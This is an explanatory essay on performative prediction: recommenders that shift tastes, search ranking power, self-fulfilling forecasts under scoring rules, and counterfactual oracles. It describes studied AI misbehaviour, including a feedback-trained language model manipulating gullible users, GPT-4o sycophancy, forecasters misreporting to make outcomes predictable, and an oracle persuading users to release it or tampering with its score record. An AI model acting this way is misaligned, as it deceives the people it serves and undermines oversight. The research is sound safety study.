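Context swapping had no significant effect here on how much the readers changed under selection, and it slowed learning when there was no selection. In the guessing game the environments were interchangeable, but the simulated news sites diverged, so a copy that moved to another site had to make different predictions for its new readers. Real audiences are probably more like the news sites than the guessing game.

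### Short-sighted and long-horizon recommenders

Krueger and colleagues' recommender was trained only to predict clicks. Many platforms instead train recommenders to maximise engagement over a longer period, which gives the recommender a direct incentive to change its users. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared the two approaches on simulated users.

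In the simulation, a user's taste is a point on a circle, and all users start near the same point. Users whose tastes lie near either of two other points choose less randomly, so a recommender can get more engagement from them. Tastes drift towards whatever users expect to see more of. One recommender counts only the engagement from a user's next choice, while another counts engagement over the whole sequence of choices.

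The researchers measured engagement in the usual way, by how well the items users chose suited their tastes at the time. They then scored the same choices by the tastes users had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random. They retrained both kinds of recommender to maximise the sum of the three measures, so that the recommenders were penalised for changing users' tastes.

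| Recommender | Engagement | Scored by starting tastes | Scored by tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Short-sighted, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon recommender got 31% more engagement than the short-sighted one by moving their tastes to a part of the circle where users were easier to please. What users ended up watching had no value by their original tastes. The short-sighted recommender moved tastes in the same direction, but much less. It influenced users but had no incentive to do so, like the loan model that the bank only retrained on its latest data.

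The penalty lowered the long-horizon recommender's engagement by about 30% and greatly reduced the shift in tastes. But the penalty relies on a judgement about which changes in taste are acceptable. A random feed only roughly approximates how people would develop if left alone, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that a recommender shouldn't try to keep tastes fixed.

On a real platform nobody can observe tastes directly, so the researchers also trained a model to infer them from logged choices, and used it to simulate users. A long-horizon recommender trained on these simulated users with the penalty did almost as well as one trained on the original users. Without the penalty, the recommender trained on the simulated users learned to manipulate, and it scored −1.24 when judged by users' starting tastes. As in Dezfouli and colleagues' game, the manipulation came from the program around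 the predictive model.

Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which manipulation is rewarded, and they warn that real tastes change in more complicated ways. We therefore can't use their numbers to estimate how much any actual recommender changes its users.

### How far a platform can move its users

Steering, or reducing error by changing the outcomes, only works if people respond to what the platform does. *Performative Power*, by Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, measures how much they respond. Take all the changes a platform could make to its system. For each change, work out how far each user's behaviour would move from what it is now, and average this over all users. Performative power is the largest of these averages:

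P = max over changes f of the average over users u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is the user's current behaviour, z_f(u) is their behaviour after change f, dist is the distance between them, and E is the expected value. The paper uses a supremum, which covers cases where no single change has the largest effect. Suppose a site has two possible changes. One would shift daily viewing by ten minutes for half its users, and the other would shift it by three minutes for everyone. The average shifts are five and three minutes, so the site's performative power over viewing time is five minutes.

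If a platform trains a model on past data, its loss after deployment is at most 4LP worse than the best it could achieve by also steering. Here P is the platform's performative power and L is the most the loss can change per unit of change in the data. A platform with no performative power therefore gains nothing by steering. The limit becomes less useful as P grows. For clicks scored by squared error, L is 1 and the loss can't exceed 1, so the limit rules nothing out once P reaches 0.25.

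In the paper's simplified market, performative power is highest for a monopoly that can personalise its decisions to each user, and zero for two firms that offer perfect substitutes. Real platforms rarely face a perfect substitute, so their power needs to be measured.

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured performative power in online search. They built a Chrome extension that randomly chose how to arrange the results of each search before the page appeared. The 85 participants used Google and Bing as they normally would from September 2023 to January 2024, and the extension recorded 56,971 clicks. It stored the position of each click but not the search query.

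Google's top result received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell 19 percentage points to 24%, a 44% drop. Moving it down two places reduced its share by 27 points. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, a result received 66% fewer clicks in second position on a page with boxes and ads than in top position on a page without them.

These figures are lower bounds on performative power because the extension tested only a few small changes. The figure for the two-place move alone exceeds 0.25, the point at which the limit on gains from steering no longer rules anything out.

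Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. A model that ranked results by past clicks would therefore roughly reproduce any of these arrangements if trained on the clicks it produced, which is why the researchers call each of them close to performatively stable. Google's order still partly reflected relevance, since its original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

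The researchers recruited the participants personally, so they may not be typical, and only about 600 of the searches were on Bing. But the European Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place move in its Google Shopping case, which led to a €2.42 billion fine. The researchers estimate that Google could redirect about 30% of the traffic of a website that gets 80% of its referrals from Google, and 70% of those while it ranks in the top two. The experiment measured only immediate clicks, not whether rankings change what people want over months or years.

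### A campaign that retrained the recommender

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a field experiment that followed users of a short-video platform for longer. The platform ran a campaign of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to go to sleep, and ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a randomly chosen group of users. During the campaign week, late-night use in this group rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign ended.

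According to the researchers, the recommender had been showing some users too little celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them these videos, it collected too few clicks to learn to recommend more. The campaign produced those clicks, and the recommender learned from them and kept promoting related videos after the campaign ended.

Luo and colleagues interpret this as revealing a taste that users already had. That is plausible, but a taste created by the campaign would produce similar clicks, and the recommender would respond in the same way. Either way, nobody had chosen the recommender for this effect, and the campaign was meant to do the opposite. Ordinary retraining was enough to turn a week of unusual recommendations into a lasting change.

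### Selection outside the loss function

Retraining alone gives a recommender no incentive to change its users. But as with the bank's loan model, the incentive returns when engineers compare versions after deploying them. The loss function may be the same in both cases, so inspecting it won't distinguish them.

**A/B tests** are designed to make this kind of comparison. A company gives two versions to two random groups of users and keeps the version that does better. *Performative Power* lists such tests among the ways a firm can steer. Suppose two versions of the video site's software make identical click predictions, but one fills the front page with clips that bore the browsers, and a tenth of the browsers leave. On old data, both versions have an error of 0.17. In the test, the version that drives people away has an error of about 0.166, so the company keeps it.

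Large platforms can detect a gap that small. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each, in which the company promoted a different category of title to each group for five weeks. What users saw changed about as much as it does in Netflix's routine tests of new algorithms. With groups that large, chance would rarely produce a gap in error above 0.001.

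Companies would probably notice if a version drove users away, because they also track how many users return. They are less likely to object to a version that makes users' habits stronger and more regular, because it improves both measures.

Choosing between versions of a recommender by session length selects partly for effects on later behaviour, even if each version only predicts the next click. This is because session length depends on what viewers do after a clip ends. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), YouTube switched its main targets from clicks to watch time and session length around 2011 and 2012.

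**Checkpoint choice** means deciding which copy of a model saved during training to use. If engineers run each checkpoint live for a week and keep the one that gets the most clicks, a checkpoint can score higher by changing users' behavior. This can't happen if they compare checkpoints on clicks recorded before any of them ran.

Chat models suggest what such selection can favour. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, then evaluated the checkpoint with the highest reward, as they expected a developer would. In conversations resembling therapy, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in users whose background suggested they were gullible, even when these were only 2% of users, while it behaved normally with everyone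 else. The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxicity. Training on the ratings already created the incentive to manipulate, but choosing the highest-scoring checkpoint would reinforce it, and average behaviour would give little warning.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions (*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, 2025). OpenAI began to withdraw the update after three days. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, some testers had found the model slightly off, but the company launched it because of good results in live A/B tests. OpenAI blamed too much training on short-term feedback and promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that people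 soon tire of, but Carroll and colleagues' simulation suggests that optimizing over a longer horizon can also strengthen the incentive to change what people want.

Tuning adjusts settings such as the learning rate, how often the model retrains and how many unfamiliar clips it tries. Population-based training, which automates tuning and checkpoint choice, exposed the incentive in Krueger and colleagues' tests. The trained models failed more often when populations were large and selection was frequent. A team that compares two versions a year probably creates a much weaker incentive than an automated system that compares hundreds of versions every day on live results.

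Randomly reassigning users to a version on every visit would work like context swapping, because if one version made its users more predictable, the other versions would benefit too. But the method failed on the simulated news site, and random reassignment would also make it harder for a company to detect slow harms, such as the extra late-night viewing that continued after the sleep campaign.

A stricter solution is consequence-invariant training, which requires that no result from deployment affect any of these choices. It also has a drawback, because it rules out acting on trials like the one that would expose a harmful hospital risk score.

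## A forecaster paid for accuracy before a bank run

The click predictor had an incentive to change its audience only when engineers chose among versions based on live results. A forecaster paid for accuracy has that incentive from the start. Proper scoring rules are the standard way to pay such a forecaster, and Oesterheld and colleagues worked out what these rules reward when the forecast affects the outcome.

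In their example, a newspaper's AI publishes the probability of a run on a certain bank, in which depositors rush to withdraw their money. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw theirs. If the newspaper announces a probability p, the run happens with probability

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

### Three forecasts that come true

The last term is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so each of these forecasts is a fixed point. Any other forecast differs from the chance of a run that results from announcing it. For example, if the newspaper announces 50%, the chance of a run is 47.6%, and if it announces 70%, the chance is 71.8%.

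Suppose the newspaper keeps replacing its forecast with the probability that the last one produced. If it starts at 50%, its next forecasts are 47.6%, 44.6% and 41.0%, and they approach 10%. If it starts at 70%, its next forecasts are 71.8%, 73.8% and 75.9%, and they approach 90%. It stays at 60% only if it starts at exactly 60%. The forecasts 10%, 60% and 90% are all performatively stable in the sense used for the loan model, because each is the best forecast of the outcome it produces. A small error shrinks with each correction near 10% and 90%, where the slope of f is 0.4 and 0.64, but grows near 60%, where the slope is 1.225.

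Suppose the newspaper rewards its AI according to the quadratic score, which for two outcomes is 1 minus twice the squared error. A perfect forecast gets the maximum score of 1.

| Announced chance of a run | Actual chance | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.838 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.820 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.520 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.820 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.892 |

An AI that had to be honest would have no reason to prefer a calm week to a run, because the two extreme fixed points earn the same. Without that requirement, its best announcement is that a run is certain. This makes the chance of a run 94.6%, so the announcement overstates the risk by 5.4 percentage points. It still earns the most, because an event with a 94.6% chance is easier to predict than one with a 90% chance. An AI that maximizes its score therefore causes the run. The next best announcement, that there will be no run,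 would give the bank a 91.9% chance of avoiding one.

The logarithmic rule never makes it worthwhile to forecast 100% when the event might not happen, because the penalty for a miss would be infinite. But the forecaster's best announcement under this rule is still about 97%, and the run then happens about 94% of the time.

### Why the best-paid forecast is almost never honest

Let G(p) be the expected score of a forecaster who announces p when the true probability is also p. For a fixed announcement, the expected score is a straight line in the true probability. Under a proper scoring rule, honesty gives the highest expected score, so G is the upper edge of these lines and curves upwards. For the quadratic score, G(p) = p² + (1 − p)², which is lowest at 50% and highest at 0% and 100%.

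Under any strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only reporting the true belief maximizes the expected score), a fixed point that lies between two others therefore has a lower expected score than at least one of them. Here, a score-maximizer does worse at 60% than at either 10% or 90%.

To see why the forecaster leaves the fixed points altogether, write g for the slope of G, and g′ and f′ for the slopes of g and f. If the forecaster raises its announcement slightly, its expected score changes at the rate

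g′(p)(f(p) − p) + g(p)f′(p)

The first term rewards moving the announcement closer to the true probability, and it is zero at a fixed point. The second rewards moving the true probability to where the outcome is easier to forecast. At 90%, g is 1.6 and f′ is 0.64, so the second term is about 1.02 and the forecaster gains by announcing a higher probability. At 10%, the second term is −0.64, and the forecaster gains by announcing a lower one.

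A fixed point strictly between 0% and 100% can therefore be the best announcement only if the second term is also zero. This requires either that small changes in the forecast don't move the outcome there, or that G is flat there, which for the quadratic score happens only at 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if the reaction function is drawn at random from a reasonably smooth distribution, the probability of this is zero. The exceptions are at 0% and 100%. If announcing 100% made a run certain, that forecast would be honest and would also earn the maximum score.

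Having only one fixed point does not help either. Suppose f(p) = 0.95p + 0.03, whose only fixed point is 60%. Announcing 60% earns 0.52. Announcing 100% earns 0.96, even though the forecast is two points too high, because it raises the event's probability to 98% and so leaves little uncertainty. The general proof uses the same idea, starting from a world in which every forecast comes true and the forecaster strictly prefers some extreme forecast. If the forecaster's influence is then weakened by a small enough amount, the forecaster still prefers the extreme forecast.

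### How dishonest, and whether a better rule would help

At the best announcement, unless it is 0% or 100%, the two terms cancel, which gives the size of the error:

p − f(p) = f′(p) × g(p)/g′(p)

For forecasts of 0 or 1, this formula gives only an upper limit on the error. The error depends on how strongly people react to the forecast, f′, and on the scoring rule, through the ratio g/g′. For the quadratic score, the ratio is p − 0.5, which is at most 0.5 in size. If the probability of a run moves by at most 0.2 points for each point in the forecast, the error is therefore at most 10 points. For the logarithmic score, the ratio never exceeds about 0.224, which lowers the limit to about 4.5 points.

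That suggests looking for a rule with a very small ratio, and with two outcomes one exists. If g(p) = e^(Kp), the ratio is 1/K everywhere, so a large enough K makes the error arbitrarily small. But a large K also makes the stakes very uneven. To keep the error within one point when the slope of f is at most 0.5, K has to be 50, and a given misreport then costs the forecaster about 4,000 times as much when the true probability is two-thirds as when it is a half. Nobody could sensibly pay a person that way, and an AI trained on such a rule might hardly learn to predict near 50%. Oesterheld and colleagues also prove that every rule with this kind of guarantee has stakes that vary exponentially, so a different formula won't solve the problem.

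Even when the exponential rule produces its most honest forecasts, it rewards one outcome more than the other. G rises with p, so the forecaster prefers the 90% fixed point to the 10% one and announces just above 90%. A mirror-image rule, with stakes that rise as p falls, would lead it to announce just under 10%. Whoever writes the rule therefore decides whether the bank has a run, possibly without noticing.

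With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee near-perfect honesty. Suppose the bank might suffer a run, find a buyer, or carry on as before. The possible forecasts fill a triangle, and G is a bowl above it. A forecaster can misreport sideways, along a contour line of the bowl, where honest forecasts all earn the same. People might react to this misreport in a way that moves the probabilities of the outcomes uphill, where the announced forecast earns more. To deter it, the rule needs contours that bend sharply, because the pay lost by misreporting sideways depends on how fast the contour curves away. But a contour that encloses a circle in the middle of the triangle can't bend sharply where it touches that circle, so under any rule there is a place where the forecaster loses little by misreporting compared with the gain.

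The smallest error that a scoring rule can guarantee therefore grows at least in proportion to the forecaster's influence. In Oesterheld and colleagues' proof, the lower bound on this error is only about 0.013 times the maximum slope of f when that slope is small. In practice, the errors of ordinary scoring rules are a much bigger problem.

The researchers simulated those errors with the quadratic score. With two outcomes and straight-line reaction functions, the error reached the limit at some fixed points for slopes up to 0.5. Above 0.5 the worst error fell, because nearly every forecast then comes close to fulfilling itself. With five outcomes, they drew 1,000 random reaction functions and kept the 948 that the software could solve within two minutes. The best-paid forecast was on average 0.10 from the truth and 0.15 from the fixed point. A distance of 0.10 is about the same as moving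 seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Errors tended to be larger when the fixed point was further from giving all five outcomes equal chances, and this mattered more than how strongly the world reacted.

Random reaction functions like these give the forecast far more influence than most published forecasts have, so the figures are not estimates for any real newspaper. The figures also depend on the forecaster knowing exactly how people will react.

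### Training that ignores the forecast's effect

An alternative to changing the rule is to leave the second term out of the training. Training software calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's numbers to raise its score. A stop-gradient makes the software treat part of that calculation as a constant. If it treats the chance of a run as a constant, all that remains is g′(p)(f(p) − p), which moves the forecast towards the truth and is zero only when the two match.

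Ordinary training on observed outcomes makes the same adjustments without special instructions. As with the click predictor, the outcome is already fixed when the software adjusts the model.

Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, show that small steps of this kind settle at a nearby fixed point if the slope of f there is below 1. Repeated retraining needs a stricter condition because full corrections can overshoot. The pollster who alternated between 55% and 45% faced a slope of −5, but she would have reached 50% if she had moved only a small part of the way each time.

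For the bank, this training produces an honest forecast of 10% or 90% and doesn't favour either. The AI will tend to end at 10% if it starts below 60%, and at 90% if it starts above. An AI that learned about banks during a financial crisis might start at 65% and end up causing a run with an honest forecast. If the AI learns from single outcomes instead of exact probabilities, a few early runs that happened by chance could also push its forecast above 60%.

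Treutlein and Hudson still prefer such a forecaster to a score-maximizer, because its reports are accurate and it doesn't pick the fixed point to serve a goal. They consider it safer if the only fixed point is safe, or if a fixed point reached at random would probably be safe. Neither condition holds for the bank. They think the safest forecasters would predict only things they cannot influence.

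The protection is also easy to lose. Oesterheld and colleagues give the example of Q-learning, which would learn the average score of each announcement and choose the one with the highest average. In the bank's case, it would announce 100%. Searching over training settings and keeping the version that scored highest in use has the same effect, as it did with the recommender.

A crowd of small forecasters can work like a stop-gradient, because each has little incentive to misreport in order to influence the outcome. Suppose that the published forecast is an average of many traders' forecasts, weighted by how much money each has in the market, and that a scoring rule pays each of them. A trader with 1% of the money has 1% of the influence on the forecast. If the slope of f is 0.5, the quadratic score gives that trader an incentive to misreport by at most a quarter of a point, compared with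 up to 25 points for a lone forecaster. If all the traders are small, the market's forecast is close to a fixed point, though it could still be the fixed point with the run.

### Asking what would happen under each response

A forecast often affects the outcome because one person or institution reads it and decides what to do. That decision-maker can ask for a separate forecast for each option, as a hospital would when using a model to predict the outcome of each treatment. In *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2025) asks whether a forecaster paid for accuracy would answer honestly.

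His example is an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. Among one type of patient, 90% die without extra care and 20% die with it. A forecaster who must give a single number cannot give an honest one, because a forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the death rate to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care, so 90% die. The forecaster is paid most for answering exactly 70%. The patients then get no extra care, 90% die, and the forecast is off by only 20 percentage points.

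Asking for two numbers solves this problem but creates another. If the forecaster truthfully reports that 90% of patients would die without extra care and 20% with it, the unit gives the care and the forecaster's expected squared error is 0.16. Suppose it instead claims that 95% would die with extra care. The unit withholds the care, 90% die as forecast, and the expected error falls to 0.09. The score doesn't penalize the lie because nobody sees what would have happened with the care. Hudson builds on a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that, with a lone forecaster, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes and options alike can guarantee that a decision-maker who picks the option with the best forecast will get the best option.

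Hudson's solution is to pay at least two forecasters, each by its own score minus the average score of the others. Making the outcome easier to predict then raises everyone's score equally, so nobody gains from it. The unit must also judge each option using only the most favourable forecast it has received for that option.

Suppose one forecaster claims that 95% of patients would die with extra care and the other truthfully says 20%. The unit uses the 20% and gives the care. The liar's error is about 0.72 and its rival's is 0.16, so the liar loses. A forecaster also loses by claiming that only 5% would die without extra care. The unit withholds the care, 90% die, and the liar's error is about 0.81, against 0.09 for an honest rival. If both forecasters tell the same lie about extra care, each earns zero, and either could earn more by switching to the truth.

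Hudson proves that whenever no forecaster could gain by changing its own reports, the decision-maker picks the option it would pick if it knew the truth. He also proves that among rules that treat outcomes and options alike, only this zero-sum kind can achieve this result. He concludes that incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident, so developers would have to build them in.

The guarantee is weaker for options that nobody takes. A forecaster has no reason to lie about them, but small errors don't reduce its pay. The options must also be specific. If a diner asks only about restaurants, a forecaster might still influence which dish she orders, for instance by predicting that she won't enjoy the expensive one. Hudson shows that a decision-maker can handle a very long list of detailed options by repeatedly comparing one half of the list with the other.

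His experiments used an artificial world with eight options and eight outcomes, in which a randomly generated neural network set the true probabilities. He deliberately let training account for how forecasts changed the decision, which a stop-gradient would prevent. With no intervention, the model became very accurate about whichever option the decision-maker chose, but its accuracy across all options rose and then dropped sharply. The decision-maker's results stopped improving at about the same point. With zero-sum training, both kinds of accuracy and the decision-maker's results kept improving.

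Hudson also tried to retrain models that had already learned to manipulate. The best method randomly switched off parts of a model to get two slightly different forecasts from it, then scored them against each other. This removed the manipulation faster and more completely than a stop-gradient did. So far, the evidence comes from a very small artificial world.

The proofs also assume that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. If two forecasters share a mistaken belief, their scores cancel out and neither is penalized for it. Real forecasters differ in what they know, and Hudson lists this case as future work.

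The method fits a hospital better than a bank run, because no single person decides how depositors respond. But the newspaper could treat its headline as the decision and ask forecasters for the chance of a run after each number it might print. Honest forecasters would answer that printing 10% leads to a 10% chance and printing 90% leads to a 90% chance. The editor, not the forecasters, would then influence whether there is a run, and she would choose what to print for its effects. That seems better than leaving the choice to a scoring rule or an accident of training, since readers can hold an editor responsible.

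### What a forecaster trained on the past learns

So far we have assumed the forecaster's aim. A real AI gets its aims, if it has any, from training, and most of its training data were recorded before it made any forecasts. It is unclear what such a system would do once its forecasts start to affect outcomes.

Demski's *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019) is an informal story about whether a general-purpose prediction machine would come to make self-fulfilling prophecies. This could happen without any scheming. Suppose a man often asks the machine what he will do that day, and tends to do what it says if the suggestion is easy to follow. If the machine keeps learning from the results, it will settle on the answers that work best as suggestions, and his days will become more and more predictable as the two unintentionally reach a fixed point.

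John Maxwell (2019), in *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, doubted that such a machine would make self-fulfilling prophecies by default, and offered the prize for an account of what could go wrong. His machine models most of the world roughly and models in detail only the parts where detail improves its predictions. It may therefore have no detailed model of itself, and without one it can't easily predict the effect of its own announcement.

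His follow-up, *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, identifies a weakness in this defence. The machine might believe that very accurate predictors exist without realising that it is one. It could then search for fixed points without knowing that the forecast is its own, by reasoning that such a predictor is about to publish a correct forecast about the bank and that the chance of a run must therefore be 10%, 60% or 90%.

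Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein put the objection more generally in an essay on oracles, AI systems that only answer questions. Historical data contain no cases in which the oracle's answer changed the outcome, so several policies fit them equally well. The oracle might report the probabilities it believes. It might choose whichever answer will score best, taking the answer's effects into account. Or it might also optimize its score on later questions, and could then favor answers that cause a run, because a closed bank is easier to predict. All three policies would behave identically in training, but only the first would give an honest forecast for the bank.

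They reply that training probably favours the honest policy because it is simpler. Both an honest oracle and a score-maximizer must work out the probabilities, but the score-maximizer must also work out what to say instead. On historical data, this extra work does not improve its score. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, similarly argues that predictive models are the easiest kind of AI to train to pursue the intended goal, because prediction is such a simple objective.

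This argument is plausible, but it describes what training tends to produce, and Hudson and Treutlein don't treat it as a guarantee. They think an oracle that ignores all the effects of its answers is unlikely to arise by default, and say they don't know how to make it more likely. Honesty also doesn't determine which fixed point to report. In their example, a forecast of either 80% or 30% for the same event would be accurate if announced. A score-maximizer would announce 80%, but an honest oracle needs some other way to choose.

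They do offer one reason for optimism. People usually avoid a course of action if they hear it will end badly for them, so a forecast that depends on people's cooperation will tend to describe something they like. They acknowledge an exception when each person does better by joining in, as when investors sell because they expect others to sell. A bank run is such a case, because each depositor who believes the 90% forecast does better by withdrawing. Together the depositors cause an outcome that almost none of them wanted.

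The simplicity argument also applies only while the forecaster doesn't influence its training data. Once the newspaper starts judging versions of its AI by how accurate their published forecasts were, the extra calculation starts to improve their scores. The newspaper can prevent this by scoring the AI only on forecasts that nobody has read.

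## An oracle scored only when nobody reads its answer

If a newspaper scored its AI's forecasts but never let anyone read them, the forecasts might be honest but they would be useless. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposed hiding a few answers, chosen at random, and scoring only those. People read the rest. The paper called this design a counterfactual oracle, because the highest-scoring answer is the one that would be right if nobody read it.

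They assumed that the system may be far more intelligent than its users and that, although it can act only by answering questions, at least one possible answer would persuade the users to release it. If release led to the maximum reward, the system would give that answer. The scoring therefore has to give that answer no reward.

### How the scoring works

Suppose a company asks an oracle for F, its profit next year. The oracle gives an answer o. A random device then triggers an "erasure event" E with a small probability, say 1%.

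If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before the company reads the answer. If there is an erasure, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the company's accounts, and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule S(F, o), such as minus the squared error, which gives the highest average reward for reporting the expected profit.

One formula covers both cases:

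R = I_E · S(F, o)

Here I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it does not. The expected reward for an answer o is therefore

P(E) × E[S(F, o) | E]

P(E) is the same whatever the oracle answers, so the best answer is the one with the highest expected score given erasure. If there is an erasure, nobody has read the answer, so the answer cannot have changed the profit:

E(F | E, o) = E(F | E) for every o

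The design depends on this independence condition, as do proper scoring rules, and erasure ensures that it holds whenever the oracle is scored. The best answer is o = E(F | E), the expected profit if nobody reads the forecast. An answer that persuaded users to release the oracle would get no reward, because the reward is already zero by the time anyone reads the answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) explains this with diagrams whose arrows run from causes to effects. An ordinary oracle's answer affects the world, and the world affects the reward, so an answer can earn more by changing the world. With a counterfactual oracle, one of those two arrows is always missing, because the answer can't affect the reward if people read it and can't affect the world if they don't. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) reaches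 the same conclusion with a diagram that shows the actual world beside one in which nobody reads the answer, where only the second world affects the reward.

Suppose the bank in the previous section has a 5% chance of a run when the newspaper prints no forecast. A forecaster maximising its quadratic score would announce that a run was certain, whereas a counterfactual oracle would answer 5%. The oracle would not have to choose among the three forecasts that come true when printed (10%, 60% and 90%), because a run has only one probability when nobody reads a forecast. But printing 5% would still influence depositors, raising the chance of a run to 8.5% and making the forecast slightly too low.

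### Twenty-six invented companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. Without a public forecast, the profits ranged from 0 to 25. A public forecast was partly self-fulfilling, because the profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8 if the oracle publicly predicted 6.

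The network learned only from erased forecasts, and its error fell to zero on those but not on the forecasts that people read. Once it had learned exactly what each company would earn if nobody read its forecast, every company with a public forecast made 30% more than the forecast, giving an average squared error of about 19. A correct public forecast for the company in the example would have been 10.5, since 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5.

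The reaction was built into the simulation, so the experiment is no evidence of how real investors behave. It does confirm that training on unread answers leads to E(F | E). It also shows that the resulting oracle is accurate only on the rare occasions when nobody reads its forecast.

### Ordinary learning on randomly chosen questions

The design also works with a program that predicts the next item in a sequence, with no reward to maximise. Its operators add a marker to the record whenever they erase a prediction, and they always ask the program to predict as though the marker were there.

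The design is close to ordinary machine learning. Wei Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) describes it as supervised learning (training on examples with known answers) that continues while the system is in use. People may see the question, but the oracle's prediction must not influence the outcome that serves as the correct answer. The random draw comes after the oracle has answered, so the oracle can't treat the scored questions differently from the others. Dai takes this point from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who argues that a system that behaves well on the scored questions must also behave well on the rest.

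Training on old records also keeps predictions from affecting outcomes, as with the click predictor, but the records go out of date. Hospitals check for this with "silent trials", in which a model makes live predictions that clinicians cannot see. *The silent trial* describes a model for detecting blockages in infants' swollen kidneys. Its AUC was 0.90 at first but 0.50 in the silent trial, which is no better than guessing. The mix of ages, the side of the blocked kidney and the image format had all changed. After the team dealt with these changes, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further sets of silent data.

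A silent trial hides every answer. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes one at a children's hospital, where researchers stored length-of-stay forecasts for 1,052 admissions over six months and compared them with the actual stays. Such a trial measures accuracy, but according to *High Time for Pathology AI*, it can't directly establish whether a tool saves clinicians time. A counterfactual oracle hides only some answers, so its operators can also see what happens when people read the others.

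### Can the oracle reach its own score?

The independence condition fails if the answer can change the outcome, or the record of the outcome, even when nobody reads the answer. Wei Dai first assumed it would be enough to keep the answer in protected storage and then calculate its distance from the outcome. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that the score comes from a physical system that the oracle might affect. He wrote that relying on a checker that is very hard to hack still means running a system that is looking for ways to hurt its users.

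Christiano replied that gradient descent, which makes small adjustments to reduce the error on each example, does not optimise for hacking the checker. Dai agreed, but said training might produce either a system that aims to be close to the true outcome or one that aims for a low recorded error, and the two would behave identically until they had a chance to tamper with the record. He then noticed that the first kind might also try to change the outcome if it could break out of its confinement. The designers need a system that treats the outcome as beyond its influence even when it isn't, which Dai called "a rather unnatural kind of agent."

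Christiano seems right about what the training rewards, but that doesn't tell us what kind of system the training will produce. It is hard to see how the small network in the 26-company experiment could tamper with anything, but Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted a design that would be safe even with an arbitrarily intelligent oracle. Dai thinks their claim that it is safe is wrong or misleading. He also worries that an oracle might predict that a hostile AI or government will one day control the records that determine its score, and give answers that suit that party.

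### Answers that leak

Armstrong and O'Rourke do not allow a company to ask again after its answer is erased, even if it asks a different oracle. If the company always asks a second oracle after an erasure and publishes its reply of 6, the profit is 7.8, so the first oracle learns to answer 7.8. If the company instead keeps asking copies of the same oracle until it gets an answer it can read, the public sees the oracle's forecast every time. Training then leads to 10.5, the forecast that comes true when published, just as it would without erasures.

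Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, expect operators to do this in practice, perhaps by rephrasing the question. They also point out that answers to related questions can reveal a hidden answer. For example, if the oracle's profit forecast is hidden but its dividend forecast is public, investors can roughly infer the profit forecast.

A company can control its own questions but not what other forecasters publish. Hudson and Treutlein imagine two AI companies that each ask a counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts as though nobody will see its own forecast, but people still see the other oracle's forecast.

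The same thing could happen with the bank. Suppose two newspapers each have a counterfactual oracle, and depositors who find no forecast in one paper read the other. When the first paper's forecast is hidden, the chance of a run depends on the second paper's forecast, and vice versa. If both oracles start at 65%, both learn to forecast 66%, then 67%, and eventually about 90%. Each forecast is accurate for the case where nobody reads it, but together they cause a run.

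The newspapers could avoid this by hiding their forecasts at the same moments. But competitors would have to cooperate, and this does nothing about forecasters who refuse. Hudson and Treutlein conclude that the oracle would have to predict a world in which oracles could not exist. Nobody knows how to train for that, because there are no such cases to learn from. The answers might also be less useful. A world without AI might still produce good research on AI safety, they suggest, but not good policies for delaying dangerous AI systems.

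### How many answers to hide

The oracle learns only from hidden answers, which help nobody at the time. Rodemann and colleagues find a similar trade-off in their theory between changing the world with predictions and learning from it.

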